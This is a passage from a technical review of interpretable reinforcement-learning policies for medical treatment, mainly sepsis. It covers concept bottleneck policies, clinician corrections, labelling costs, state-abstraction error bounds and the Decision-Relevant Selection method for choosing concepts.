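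Three risk groups are easier to read than 19 regions, but their names can be misleading. "Low risk" is defined as a death rate of up to 40%, although the low-risk clusters in the published results had rates of 4.2% or less. The same results list clusters 97 and 108 in both the low-risk and high-risk groups. Every patient in the high-risk clusters died, which is surprising for a grouping meant for newly admitted patients. The clustering used measurements taken over time, so it may have used information that doctors would not have at admission.

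The groups also do not explain the choice of treatment. A neural network uses 30 variables to choose a treatment, two other prediction models can override that choice, and a language model then writes a justification for the final one. Kumar and colleagues report that the whole system matched the recorded treatment 83% of the time. This measures how well the system imitates doctors, not whether patients would do better. The team did not test whether clinicians could use the groups or the justifications to find mistakes.

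### How the choice of variables changes the advice

All of these methods start from variables that people chose. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested how much that choice matters by training a neural network policy on 7,956 patients with sepsis and changing one part of the design at a time. When they left past treatment out of the state, the policy recommended 1.6 to 1.8 times as much vasopressor and 1.7 to 3.1 times as much fluid. It recommended some vasopressor at every step, which Lu and colleagues call obviously harmful.

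They offer a likely explanation. Treatment does cumulative harm, so patients who have already had a lot tend to do worse, and their doctors give them less. If the state omits earlier doses, the data show only that patients currently getting little treatment do badly, and the policy learns to recommend more. Three earlier sepsis studies that used similar networks had left out treatment history.

When a patient's state includes previous doses, a policy can rely on them too heavily. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a policy in a simulator built from about 17,000 sepsis records. The policy achieved the best survival possible in the simulator, but Gross removed inputs one at a time and found that it relied mainly on previous doses and much less on changes in the patient's condition. Such a policy could fail with real patients,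 and clinicians could not detect this risk from its survival score alone.

In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the AI Clinician with fewer variables. The version with all 48 variables recommended no drugs 15% of the time. A version with six, including heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, recommended no drugs 12% of the time and high vasopressor doses more often. The best of 250 attempts scored 90.4 with 48 variables and 97.3 with six. They conclude that heart and breathing measurements carry the critical information.

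Their own comparisons weaken that conclusion. A policy that never gave any drugs scored 92.9, more than the full model, which used 48 measurements. A policy based on six variables chosen for being uninformative, including sex and body weight, scored 91.0. A score that is higher for never treating sepsis than for the full model is a poor guide to which variables a state needs.

The length of each time step matters too. Lu and colleagues' policy recommended vasopressors 40% more often with four-hour steps than with one-hour steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. Steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, though only with one of the two training methods. Most sepsis studies have kept the AI Clinician's four-hour steps.

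### What a short table leaves out

The woman with pneumonia has a mean arterial pressure of 58, so she would be a candidate for the decision-region method. She is already receiving fluid and noradrenaline. If the table recommends "both", her doctor learns nothing about whether to raise either dose. Zhang and colleagues left doses out because their data did not support them, and they argue that the amount is fairly clear once a doctor has chosen the type of treatment. But for a patient already receiving both, most of the decision is how much of each to give.

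She may also get no advice. If nearly all doctors treated patients like her the same way, she is outside every region, and the method assumes that the doctors were right. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) presents a policy that explicitly tells the doctor when it has no recommendation. It changes current practice only if the records contain enough examples of an action and the action's estimated value is at least as high as that of usual care. The paper, which shares a senior author with Zhang's, describes the 2022 method as a heuristic with no theoretical guarantees, and proves limits on how much worse than current practice its own policy could be.

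Averages can also hide important differences within a region. For example, a region might contain equal numbers of patients who are bleeding and patients with heart failure. Suppose fluid raises survival from 70% to 90% in the first group and lowers it from 80% to 60% in the second. Overall, 75% survive with or without fluid, so the table shows no difference, even though the choice matters greatly for every patient. The splitting rule would miss this if doctors gave fluid equally often to both groups, because it compares only the averages of treated and untreated patients. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) also lists mixed states among the limitations of dividing patients into discrete groups.

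Looking at individual patients can reveal errors that a table of regional averages would not show. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), clinicians compared a policy's advice with the full record of a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had already stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors, but the policy recommended continuing aggressive treatment. The model behind the policy also predicted that she would often leave intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, although doctors would normally wean a patient off them and monitor her first.

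Zhang and colleagues hope that doctors can eventually use their recommendations as a guideline, without a computer at the bedside. But a doctor would first have to know which region the patient is in, and she has no rule for working that out herself. A computer formed the regions from many variables, and a region's average blood pressure and lactate don't determine which patients belong to it. With a decision tree, she could place a patient in a leaf by answering the questions that lead to it.

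## Policies that decide through named concepts

A decision tree can use only what is in the patient's record, and some information a doctor would want a policy to consider is not recorded as a number. For example, someone usually has to look at a scan or an X-ray to tell whether a patient has fluid on the lungs. A *concept policy* is designed for such cases. Its *concept predictor* turns the raw data into named statements, and the policy chooses an action from those statements alone.

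### One decision and one correction

Let *s* be the raw state. The concept predictor *g* computes a list of *k* concepts, each usually 0 or 1, and the rest of the policy, *f*, turns the list into an action:

$$g(s)=(c_1,\dots,c_k),\qquad \pi(s)=f(g(s))$$

Because *f* never receives *s* itself, two patients with the same concept values get the same action.

Suppose a concept policy must choose between more fluid and more noradrenaline for the woman with pneumonia. Four of its five concepts come from her table and need only simple cut-offs. A neural network predicts the fifth, fluid on the lungs, from her chest X-ray. Pneumonia causes white patches that can look like fluid, and the network gives a probability of 0.8, which counts as "yes". In this invented policy, *f* adds up points for every concept that is true and picks the action with the higher total.

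| Concept | Predicted | Corrected | Points for fluid | Points for noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | Yes | Yes | +1 | +3 |
| Raised lactate | Yes | Yes | +2 | 0 |
| Low urine output | Yes | Yes | +1 | 0 |
| Already on a high vasopressor dose | No | No | 0 | −2 |
| Fluid on the lungs | Yes | No | −3 | 0 |

Fluid scores 1 and noradrenaline scores 3 with the predicted concepts, so the policy recommends more noradrenaline. But her doctor has examined her lungs with ultrasound and is confident that the patches are only infection. The doctor changes the last concept to "no", and *f* runs again. Fluid now scores 4 and noradrenaline still scores 3, so the policy recommends more fluid instead. Researchers call correcting a concept in this way an *intervention*.

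The correction changes only the input to *f* and leaves the concept predictor as it was. Four hours later, the predictor would probably make the same mistake with the same X-ray, and someone would have to correct it again unless the software had kept the first correction. This repeated work does not arise when the model makes only a single diagnosis.

The doctor can also change a concept to see how the policy would treat a different patient. Five yes-or-no concepts have 32 combinations, so an auditor could print the whole policy on one page. But changing "low blood pressure" to "no" shows only what the policy would then recommend, not what would happen if this patient's blood pressure recovered.

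In this example *f* is a short sum, but in many research systems it is a neural network too. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) describes a policy trained to play the video game Pong, with 57 yes-or-no concepts and two hidden layers of 256 units each. The concepts have about 144 quadrillion combinations. Most can't occur in the game, but the rest are still far too many to read through. With a policy like that, a person can check each statement but can't read the rule that combines them.

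### Three ways to train the two parts

The design comes from image recognition. In 2009, researchers built programs that recognised faces and animals through named attributes, but neural networks that predicted the answer directly from the image soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tried the idea again with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One task was to grade arthritis severity in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had labelled, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

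They compared three ways of training. In *independent* training, *g* learns to predict the concepts from the images, while *f* learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. The two parts work together only when the system is in use. In *sequential* training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions, including the wrong ones. In *joint* training, both learn at once by minimising

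$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{concepts}}$$

where the first term measures errors in the final answer and the second measures errors in the concepts. If λ is small, the computer can improve the answers by letting the concept values drift away from what their names mean.

| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
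| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays but did on the birds, where joint training recovered most of the loss. The X-ray task suited the method well because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. Doctors have no comparable definition of which facts determine the right dose in sepsis, so the X-ray result may overstate how well the method would work there.

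Koh and colleagues then simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, independent training gave the best results because it trains *f* on true concepts. Sequential and joint training adapt *f* to the predictor's usual mistakes, so accurate values differ from the inputs it was trained on.

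In a jointly trained model with a λ of only 0.01, corrections made the grades slightly worse. In a hospital, a doctor who rightly corrected a statement could therefore get worse advice. Koh and colleagues conclude that good accuracy on the task and the concepts is not enough to predict how well corrections will work. They also found that corrections helped less when *f* was a simple weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, and they could not explain why. If that holds elsewhere, the rule that is easiest to read may not be the one that benefits most from corrections.

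Sequential and joint training can also let concept values carry information beyond their meaning, a problem known as *leakage*. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) investigates related failures on the same kinds of X-rays and bird photographs. On this evidence, independent training is the safest choice for a policy that doctors will inspect and correct, even if it makes the policy slightly less accurate.

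### Robots playing tag

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) applies the design to reinforcement learning in a game of tag between two teams of robots. The attackers try to reach a goal, and the defenders, which learn by reinforcement, try to tag them first. The defenders' concepts include each attacker's direction and distance, whether an attacker is close enough to tag, which one to pursue, and whether the attackers are sweeping left, sweeping right or moving at random. The researchers trained both parts jointly, adding the concept error to the usual objective of earning reward. The thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses the same kind of combined objective.

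Zabounidis and colleagues compared three policies. The "hard" policy made decisions using only the five kinds of concept. The "soft" policy left out the direction and distance concepts but had an extra unlabelled channel, a *residual connection*, through which other information could pass. The third policy was an ordinary network with no concepts. The table gives the defenders' win rates with two robots on each side.

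| Policy | Simulation | Simulation, corrected | Real robots | Real robots, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 83% | 84% | 25% | 95% |
| Soft | 51% | 55% | 10% | 0% |
| Ordinary network | 19% | – | 35% | – |

In simulation the hard policy rarely mispredicted its concepts, so correcting them helped little. The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, and the predictor got the attackers' strategy wrong 53% of the time. When a computer program supplied the correct concepts, the hard policy went from 5 wins in 20 games to 19. Its rule for choosing actions still worked, and wrong concepts had caused nearly all of its losses. Nobody could have located the fault this way in an ordinary network. The ordinary network's 35% is less impressive than it looks, because its robots had learned to drive in circles, tagging constantly, whatever their opponents did.

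No person could provide all these corrections, because the program used exact positions from a motion-capture system to correct every wrong concept at every moment. When it corrected only range, target and strategy, which a human observer might manage, the hard policy won 4 games in 20, no better than without help. It won 16 when the program corrected only direction and distance, and 12 when the program corrected range and target as well. That difference could easily be chance in so few games, though Zabounidis and colleagues also found that the extra corrections made the robots' predictions of strategy worse. The soft policy could not benefit because its information about direction and distance passed through the unlabelled channel, where the program could not correct it.

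Koh and colleagues found that concepts helped when conditions changed. When they pasted birds onto unfamiliar backgrounds, the ordinary network misidentified 63% of them, compared with 48% to 50% for the networks that used concepts. A beak looks much the same against any background, but the tag robots' concepts became hard to predict when the policy moved from simulated robots to real ones. A hospital adopting a concept policy from elsewhere would therefore first have to test the concept predictor on its own patients.

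### Does the concept drive the action?

A fairly easy way to test whether a concept influences a policy at all is to change the concept's value and watch the action. When Zabounidis and colleagues forced the value for "within range" to "yes", the robots became much more likely to tag. *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a parallel early study, used similar changes to detect when several programs had learned to coordinate. Concepts can also help people find a fault in what a policy has learned, as *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) shows with Pong.

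*Prism* (2026) reports a similar test on the board game Go. The researchers took 500 positions, replaced the concept assigned to each with five alternatives, and found that the chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. They also suppressed concepts one at a time by playing a random move whenever the concept was active. Suppressing C16 lowered the program's win rate against GnuGo, a free Go program, from 100% to 51.8%. Suppressing any one of 60 of the other concepts changed the win rate by less than five percentage points.

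C16 clearly influences the policy's decisions, but a Go player can learn no more from its name than a doctor can from "cluster 412". Influence and meaning therefore need separate tests. To test meaning, someone has to compare the concept's values with a knowledgeable person's labels for the same situations.

### The cost of labels

A simulator can supply the true value of every concept at every step, but with real data, people often have to supply it. The joint training used by Zabounidis and colleagues needs a label for every state the program encounters while learning. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on five games and simple control tasks, where joint training used 1 million to 15 million labels. Their own algorithm, also called LICORICE, used 300 to 5,000.

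LICORICE alternates between learning concepts and learning the policy. In each round, it runs the current policy and collects states, skipping many because consecutive frames are nearly identical. People label some of these states, and LICORICE trains the concept predictor *g* on the labels. It then freezes *g* and trains *f* to earn more reward using the predicted concepts.

The rounds matter because the states a program encounters depend on how well it plays. In one task, the program must find a key and open a door. Early in training it rarely opens the door, so labels collected only then would include few examples of an open door. A team working from hospital records would not have this problem during training, because the records have already been collected. The problem could still arise once doctors started following the policy, if patients then reached conditions that were rare in the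 records.

LICORICE trains five concept predictors on the labels it already has, then sends the states on which they disagree to a person for labeling. At least one predictor must be wrong about each of these states, whereas labeling a state on which all five agree would probably improve them little. The method can miss mistakes that all five predictors share.

Needing fewer labels could make such a project feasible in a hospital. If a doctor took one minute to label a patient's state, 5,000 labels would take about 83 hours. Labelling all of the roughly 200,000 steps the AI Clinician learned from would take more than 3,300 hours.

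Ye and colleagues report that their policies earned about as much reward as policies trained with far more labels. In Pong, however, a policy trained with 1,000 labels reached 99% of the best reward even though its concept error was 65%. This is possible because *f* learns from the frozen predictor's output, including its errors. If the value for "ball moving left" is wrong in a consistent way, *f* can learn what it indicates and still play well. High reward is therefore no evidence that the concept values are correct. A person who corrected such a value might make the policy play worse, just as corrections worsened the results of the X-ray model trained with a small λ.

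The team also tried replacing human labellers with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that can interpret images. The resulting policies earned 83% and 88% of the best reward in two grid worlds, where a program moves between squares on a simple map, but less than 25% in the other three tasks. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so these failures may be out of date. Doctors would still have to check a sample of any model's labels for medical concepts before relying on them.

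*LICORICE* also tested the effect of correcting concepts. In three of the tasks, the researchers changed each yes-or-no or category label with a probability of 20%, then restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the most useful. Reward rose as they corrected more concepts. In the task with the key, changing only whether the door was open was enough to change what the program did. The errors were random, but a real predictor's mistakes tend to cluster in the situations that are hardest to predict.

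### Concepts from a network that already exists

Labels would matter less if researchers could work out which concepts a trained network already uses. One approach is *distillation*, in which researchers run the network on many states, record its actions, and train a simpler model to copy them. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) combines distillation with concepts.

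In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles trained neural networks for sepsis treatment on intensive care records from MIMIC-III, then distilled them into shallow decision trees. The trees split on measurements, so the policy is readable without a concept predictor. *Black Box to Bedside*, a companion abstract, reports that the trees copied the networks almost perfectly and that the networks' agreement with clinicians rose from 0.231 to 0.906. The high agreement is unsurprising because the researchers had trained the networks partly to imitate clinicians.

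The guarantee distillation provides depends on which model the hospital uses. If doctors use the tree, they can read the actual policy, and it no longer matters what the network would have done. If they use the network and keep the tree as an explanation, they have the same problem as with the AI Clinician's random forest, because the tree can disagree with the network. Suppose the two give the same advice in 98% of 10,000 test cases. The other 200 could include most of the patients with a rare complication, and for them the tree would describe a treatment the network does not recommend.

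Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead tried to describe single neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. They ran trained networks on 10,000 states from blackjack and a simulated moon landing, and recorded when each neuron was active. They then wrote basic concepts by hand, such as "the player's cards total 17", and had a computer search for the combination of up to five concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matched each neuron's activity.

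The score for each match between a neuron and a description is the number of states where the neuron was active and the description true, divided by the number where at least one of these held. The maximum is 1. In blackjack, "the player's total is between 17 and 21" scored 0.92 for one neuron. Another neuron's best description scored only 0.60, so in 40% of the states where the neuron was active or the description true, only one of the two held.

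Jiang and colleagues checked their descriptions by changing the card total. At 20, the first neuron was active and the program took no more cards. At 14, the neuron was inactive and the program took another card. This supports the method less strongly than they think, because any competent player takes a card more readily at 14 than at 20, and changing the total affects the whole network. To show that this neuron drives the decision, they would need to keep the cards the same and switch off only the neuron.

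Koh and colleagues found that concepts are harder to recover from a finished network than to build in. They trained *probes* (simple models) to predict the X-ray concepts from an ordinary network's internal activity. The typical concept error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for networks trained to use the concepts. Even an accurate probe would not let a doctor correct the network, because nobody would know how to change its activity for one concept without affecting others. Methods like this can suggest what a network responds to, but they can't guarantee that it uses a concept as described or that nothing else affects its decisions.

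### Tests on medical data

Koh and colleagues' arthritis grader used concepts on real medical data, but it makes a single prediction and does not learn a treatment policy. Lan and colleagues derived their sepsis trees from real hospital records using reinforcement learning, but without a concept predictor. Zabounidis and colleagues used simulated and real robots, while *LICORICE*, *Prism* and the study of single neurons used only games and simulators.

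An experiment by Raman and colleagues on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes is the closest to a medical test of a concept policy. The patients exist only in the UVA/Padova simulator, a computer model of how blood sugar responds to food and insulin, though Raman and colleagues describe it as a real-world healthcare environment. Every five minutes, the policy chooses a dose using concepts based on six quantities, including current blood sugar, its recent trend, the carbohydrates eaten and the insulin still active in the body.

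The concepts are cut-offs applied to numbers the simulator provides, so the predictor is always right, and the researchers did not test corrections in this task. When they added errors to the concepts, even 95% accuracy was not enough for near-optimal control of blood sugar, but it was enough to score 93 out of 100 in a grid world. A few wrong concepts may matter more when each dose keeps affecting the patient for hours.

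Average accuracy also doesn't show where the mistakes occur. Raman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even concept predictors that are almost always right can assign identical concept values to the two situations whose action values differ most. In insulin dosing, these might be a patient whose blood sugar is dangerously low and one whose blood sugar is very high. Before relying on a concept predictor, a hospital would need to know how often it confuses patients like these, even if its overall accuracy is 95%.

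## Choosing which concepts a policy may use

Developers must choose which concepts a concept predictor should predict before they can train it. The list has to be short, because people must label every concept for training and a doctor must be able to check them all at the bedside. The invented policy for the woman with pneumonia used five concepts, and a different five could be just as easy to understand but lead to much worse advice. Suppose its developers had replaced "fluid on the lungs" with "blood group A". A laboratory can confirm her blood group, but it has no bearing on whether she needs fluid or noradrenaline. Patients who differed only in whether they had fluid on the lungs would then have the same concept values, so the policy would give them the same advice.

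A useful concept separates states that require different actions. Raman and colleagues call such concepts *decision-relevant*. Their method for finding them, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), builds on an older theory about grouping states.

### How far apart two patients are

A *state abstraction* is a grouping of states that a policy then treats as one. The AI Clinician's 750 clusters are an abstraction, and so is a list of yes-or-no concepts, since all patients with the same answers form one group. To judge a grouping, researchers need to know how much the states inside a group differ. Raman and colleagues define the distance between two states as the largest difference in action value for any single action:

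$$D_{s,s'}=\max_a\,\lvert Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)\rvert$$

Two hypothetical patients differ only in whether they have fluid on the lungs, and their outcomes are 18 steps away. The patient with clear lungs has an 85% chance of survival if given more fluid and 80% if given more noradrenaline, which gives action values of 58 and 50 under the AI Clinician's scoring method. The other patient has a 70% chance if given more fluid and 80% if given more noradrenaline, which gives action values of 33 and 50. The action values differ by 25 for fluid and by 0 for noradrenaline, so the distance is 25.

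The *abstraction error*, ε, is the largest distance between any two states with the same concept values. If the list omits "fluid on the lungs", ε is at least 25. A single pair of patients can determine ε, even if the list works well for everyone else.

This distance also reflects differences in how likely patients are to survive, even when they need the same treatment, which a doctor might not expect. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of survival with fluid and 85% with noradrenaline, while a much sicker one has 50% and 45%. Both should get fluid, yet the distance between them is 67. Adding "severely ill" to the list would separate this pair and remove a larger error than adding "fluid on the lungs", but it would not change either patient's treatment.

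Such differences can still matter while a program is learning. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) describes a toy problem in which a program makes two moves. One first move earns 1 point and leads to a position where the second move can earn only 1 more. The other earns nothing but leads to a position where the second move can earn 3. The same second move is best in both positions, so a program that already has the best policy does not need to tell them apart. A program that is still learning does, because if it treats the two positions as one, both first moves seem to lead to the same place, and it chooses the one that earns a point immediately.

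*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) gives the general result that grouping states with equal action values preserves the best policy, but if the grouped states share only the same best action, standard learning methods can settle on a worse policy. In a hospital, stable and deteriorating patients might need the same dose now, but a program that merges them cannot learn which earlier treatment made patients deteriorate. The program can therefore need a severity concept to learn a policy even if it doesn't need one to apply it.

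Whether a concept matters can also depend on the situation. In another of Jong and Stone's examples, a taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The destination doesn't affect the best move until the passenger is in the taxi. Jong and Stone also note that if a state contains two copies of an important variable, a program can ignore either copy but not both. Tests that remove one concept at a time can therefore miss that the variable matters. *Prism* suppressed concepts one at a time in Go and found that most made little difference. Some of these may have been unimportant, and others may have had a near-duplicate.

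### What the bound on lost value guarantees

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on how much a policy can lose by treating grouped states as one:

$$V^{*}(s)-V_{c}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here *V\** is the value of the best policy that uses the full state, and *V_c* is the value of the best policy for the grouped states when it runs in the original problem. One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because small errors in the grouped action values add up over future steps, and the other because the policy acts on those values at every step. The factor of 2 covers the case where the estimated value of a bad action is too high and that of a good action is too low.

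Suppose γ is 0.9, each reward is between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.1. The bound then allows a loss of 0.2/0.01 = 20. But the largest possible return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so no policy can lose more than 10, and the bound guarantees nothing. Abel and colleagues call the bound meaningless once it reaches the largest possible return, which happens here when ε is 0.05.

Medical policies usually have a γ closer to 1, which makes the bound looser. With the AI Clinician's γ of 0.99, the bound is 20,000 times ε. The AI Clinician's values lie between −100 and 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.01. For patients 18 steps from the outcome, this means grouping only those whose chances of survival under every treatment differ by no more than about 6 in 100,000. No hospital could estimate survival anywhere near that precisely, though a bound designed for stays of at most 18 steps would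 allow a larger ε.

Raman and colleagues write that a tighter bound is difficult to obtain, but a 1994 result by Singh and Yee gives one if developers calculate the action values before they group the states. As *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) restates it, a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimated value loses at most 2/(1−γ) times the largest error in those estimates. If developers average the true action values within each group, no estimate is off by more than ε, so the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ). In the example with a γ of 0.9, the policy loses at most 2 out of a possible 10.

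The order matters because errors accumulate when a program learns its values from states that are already grouped, as the AI Clinician did. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) gives examples in which a common method of this kind loses nearly as much as the squared bound allows. Even the tighter bound is informative about the AI Clinician only if the survival chances of patients in the same group differ by at most 0.6 percentage points.

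Abstraction error can still help compare groupings. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that in every experiment, allowing a larger ε produced fewer states and a greater loss of value, though the rate varied between tasks. A smaller ε is therefore a reasonable sign of a better list of concepts, but it doesn't show that the list is good enough.

### The four-state example

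Raman and colleagues illustrate the choice of concepts with a ring of positions numbered 1 to 4. On each turn, a program can stay or step to either neighbour. It gets a reward of 1 for each turn it starts at position 1 or 3, and nothing at 2 or 4, so it should stay at odd positions and step away from even ones. The policy may use only one concept, either "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by 3". With γ = 0.9, the action values are as follows.

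| Position | Value of staying | Value of stepping | Even | Divisible by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 | No | No |
| 2 | 8.1 | 9 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 10 | 9.1 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 8.1 | 9 | Yes | No |

The concept "even" groups position 1 with 3 and position 2 with 4. The action values within each pair are identical, so ε is 0 and the policy earns 9.5 on average, the maximum possible. "Divisible by 3" is just as clear to a reader, but it groups positions 1, 2 and 4. The policy must choose one action for all three, so it steps, which is the wrong action at position 1, and earns 9.1 on average.

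With the worse concept, ε is 1.9, the difference between staying at 1 and staying at 2. The squared bound allows a loss of up to 380 and the tighter bound up to 38, but the actual loss is at most 0.9. Choosing the concept with the lower abstraction error gives the right one here, but both bounds greatly overstate the loss from using the wrong one.

### How Decision-Relevant Selection works

With four positions and two concepts, a person can compare the options by hand. In Pong there are 228 candidate concepts, and training a policy on every possible list would be hopeless. DRS needs only one ordinary policy, trained on the full state without concepts. The researchers run it to collect states, estimate the action values with a neural network, and calculate the distance between every pair of states. A solver then looks for the best list of at most *k* concepts:

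$$\min_{x,Y}\sum_{s,s'}D_{s,s'}(1-Y_{s,s'})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j x_j\le k,\quad Y_{s,s'}\le\sum_j x_j\,\mathbf{1}[c_j(s)\neq c_j(s')]$$

The variable *x_j* is 1 if concept *j* is on the list. *Y* is 1 for a pair of states that the list separates, which requires at least one listed concept to differ between them. The solver minimises the total distance between the states in pairs that the list does not separate.

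The full problem has two more constraints. The first requires the list to separate at least a share ρ of the pairs whose best actions differ, so that differences in severity don't take up the whole list. The second allows a pair to count as separated only if every pair with a larger distance also counts as separated.

Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the list with the smallest possible ε, but the proof, in their appendix, depends on the order constraint. Suppose one list merges a single pair of patients at distance 10, while another merges 20 pairs at distance 1. The total distances are 10 and 20, so without the order constraint the solver picks the first list, although its ε is ten times as large. That could be the wrong choice in medicine, where merging two patients who need opposite treatments may matter more than 20 harmless merges.

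The experiments omit the order constraint and set ρ to 0.75, whereas the proof assumes ρ = 0, so the guarantee does not cover the tested version. The researchers dropped the constraint because it was too strict in practice, and restoring it lowered the reward in CartPole, a simple balancing task.

Choosing the best list of concepts is NP-hard, so the computing time can grow very quickly with the number of concepts. In practice, the solver finished in under ten minutes because few combinations of concepts occur. Only 1,951 combinations appeared in 200,000 steps of Pong.

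A hospital would have more trouble with the action values. Raman and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within δ of the truth, the chosen list's ε is at most 4δ larger than it could have been. But δ is the largest error across all states and actions, and estimates from records can be badly wrong for treatments that doctors rarely gave. For example, Gottesman and colleagues' algorithm wrongly rated minimal treatment highly for the sickest patients. If such an error made these patients' action values resemble those of milder cases, DRS could leave out the concept that separates the two groups. A doctor couldn't discover the mistake from the list, which would be short and look sensible.

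### Allowing for predictors that make mistakes

A second version, DRS-log, accounts for the accuracy of each concept predictor. Suppose two patients differ in one concept, which is predicted with 85% accuracy. Their predicted values still differ if the predictor is right about both patients or wrong about both, which happens with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 0.75. At 95% accuracy, the probability is about 0.91. If the patients differ in two listed concepts, each predicted with 85% accuracy, the probability that at least one predicted value still differs is about 0.94. DRS-log may therefore choose two less accurately predicted concepts over one more accurately predicted concept, which protects against prediction errors but gives the doctor more to check.

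The calculation assumes errors are independent. In a hospital, one faulty blood pressure sensor could make several concepts wrong at once, and a second concept would then add little protection. The formula also counts two patients as separated when the predictor is wrong about both, although each then gets the other's concept value. At 95% accuracy, this happens in only 0.25% of cases.

No list of concepts can protect against the worst possible errors. In their proof, Raman and colleagues take the two states that are furthest apart and, at one of them, reverse the prediction of every concept that distinguishes it from the other. The predicted concepts are then the same for both states, even though no predictor is wrong about more than one state. The same construction works for any list.

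### Results in games and a glucose simulator

The researchers tested DRS in CartPole, the video games Pong and Boxing, a simulator of type 1 diabetes, and MiniGrid, where a program must find a key and open a door. Each policy could use a quarter of the candidate concepts, and they ran every experiment with six random seeds. They compared DRS with three simpler methods. The first picked concepts at random, the second picked those that varied most between states, and the third, a "greedy" method, picked those that individually best accounted for differences in action value.

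| Environment | Gain over the best simpler method, perfect concepts | Gain after simulated corrections |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid | 28% | 87% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Pong | None (poor result) | 4% |
| Glucose simulator | 44% | Not tested |

It is fairly clear why DRS did better in MiniGrid. On average, it chose three of the four concepts for the direction the program is facing, while the variance and greedy methods chose none. Direction matters for almost every move, as someone who knows the game could have predicted. DRS also kept the vertical positions of the key and the door but dropped the horizontal ones, and a reviewer would want to know why.

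The Pong result is harder to explain. DRS did poorly when the concepts were always correct, but did as well as possible when a neural network predicted them with at least 95% accuracy. Raman and colleagues suggest that the chosen concepts make better use of uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that the researchers did not round the network's output to yes or no. A score for "the ball is above the middle" might also indicate how far above, which a correct yes-or-no answer cannot. In that case, the theory of abstraction error would not describe this test well, because it assumes that many states share the same concept values.

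Percentages like these also depend on where the scale begins. For glucose, the researchers set the bottom of the scale at a reward of −20 and the top at 40, based on how their policies performed. If the best simpler method earned −5 and DRS earned 1.6, they would score 25 and 36, a gain of 44%. With the bottom at −80, they would score 62.5 and 68, a gain of 9%. The appendix also reports a gain of 131% for glucose with ten concepts, apparently the same number of concepts as in the main test, and does not explain why the gain differs.

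A program corrected a random half of the concepts for each method, and the table shows how much more reward DRS then earned than the best alternative. That gain includes the lead DRS already had before the corrections. In CartPole, correcting half the concepts raised DRS's own reward by only 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. The researchers had also deliberately undertrained the predictors in the other three games to create mistakes worth correcting.

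Raman and colleagues prove that better lists benefit more from corrections, but they assume much of that conclusion. For example, they assume that a list with a smaller ε always gives a better policy when the concepts are correct. In CartPole, restoring the constraint meant to minimise ε made the policy worse, which is evidence against this assumption. DRS-log sometimes did worse than DRS after corrections, because it had chosen concepts to suit the uncorrected predictor. A hospital would therefore have to estimate how often doctors will correct a policy before choosing the best list.

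None of the tests involved people or patient records, and the correction test left out the glucose simulator, the only medical environment. The results support using DRS to shorten a list of concepts in a simulator, where action values are fairly easy to estimate. They don't show that it would choose good concepts for treating sepsis, or that doctors would find its lists easier to correct.

The researchers also compared DRS with human choices, using the bird photographs from Koh and colleagues' study. People had earlier cut 312 labelled features down to 112, and DRS selected the same 112. The method that picks the features that vary most also selected them, so the match probably reflects how people had shortened the list more than it reflects decision-relevance.

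### Concepts proposed from data

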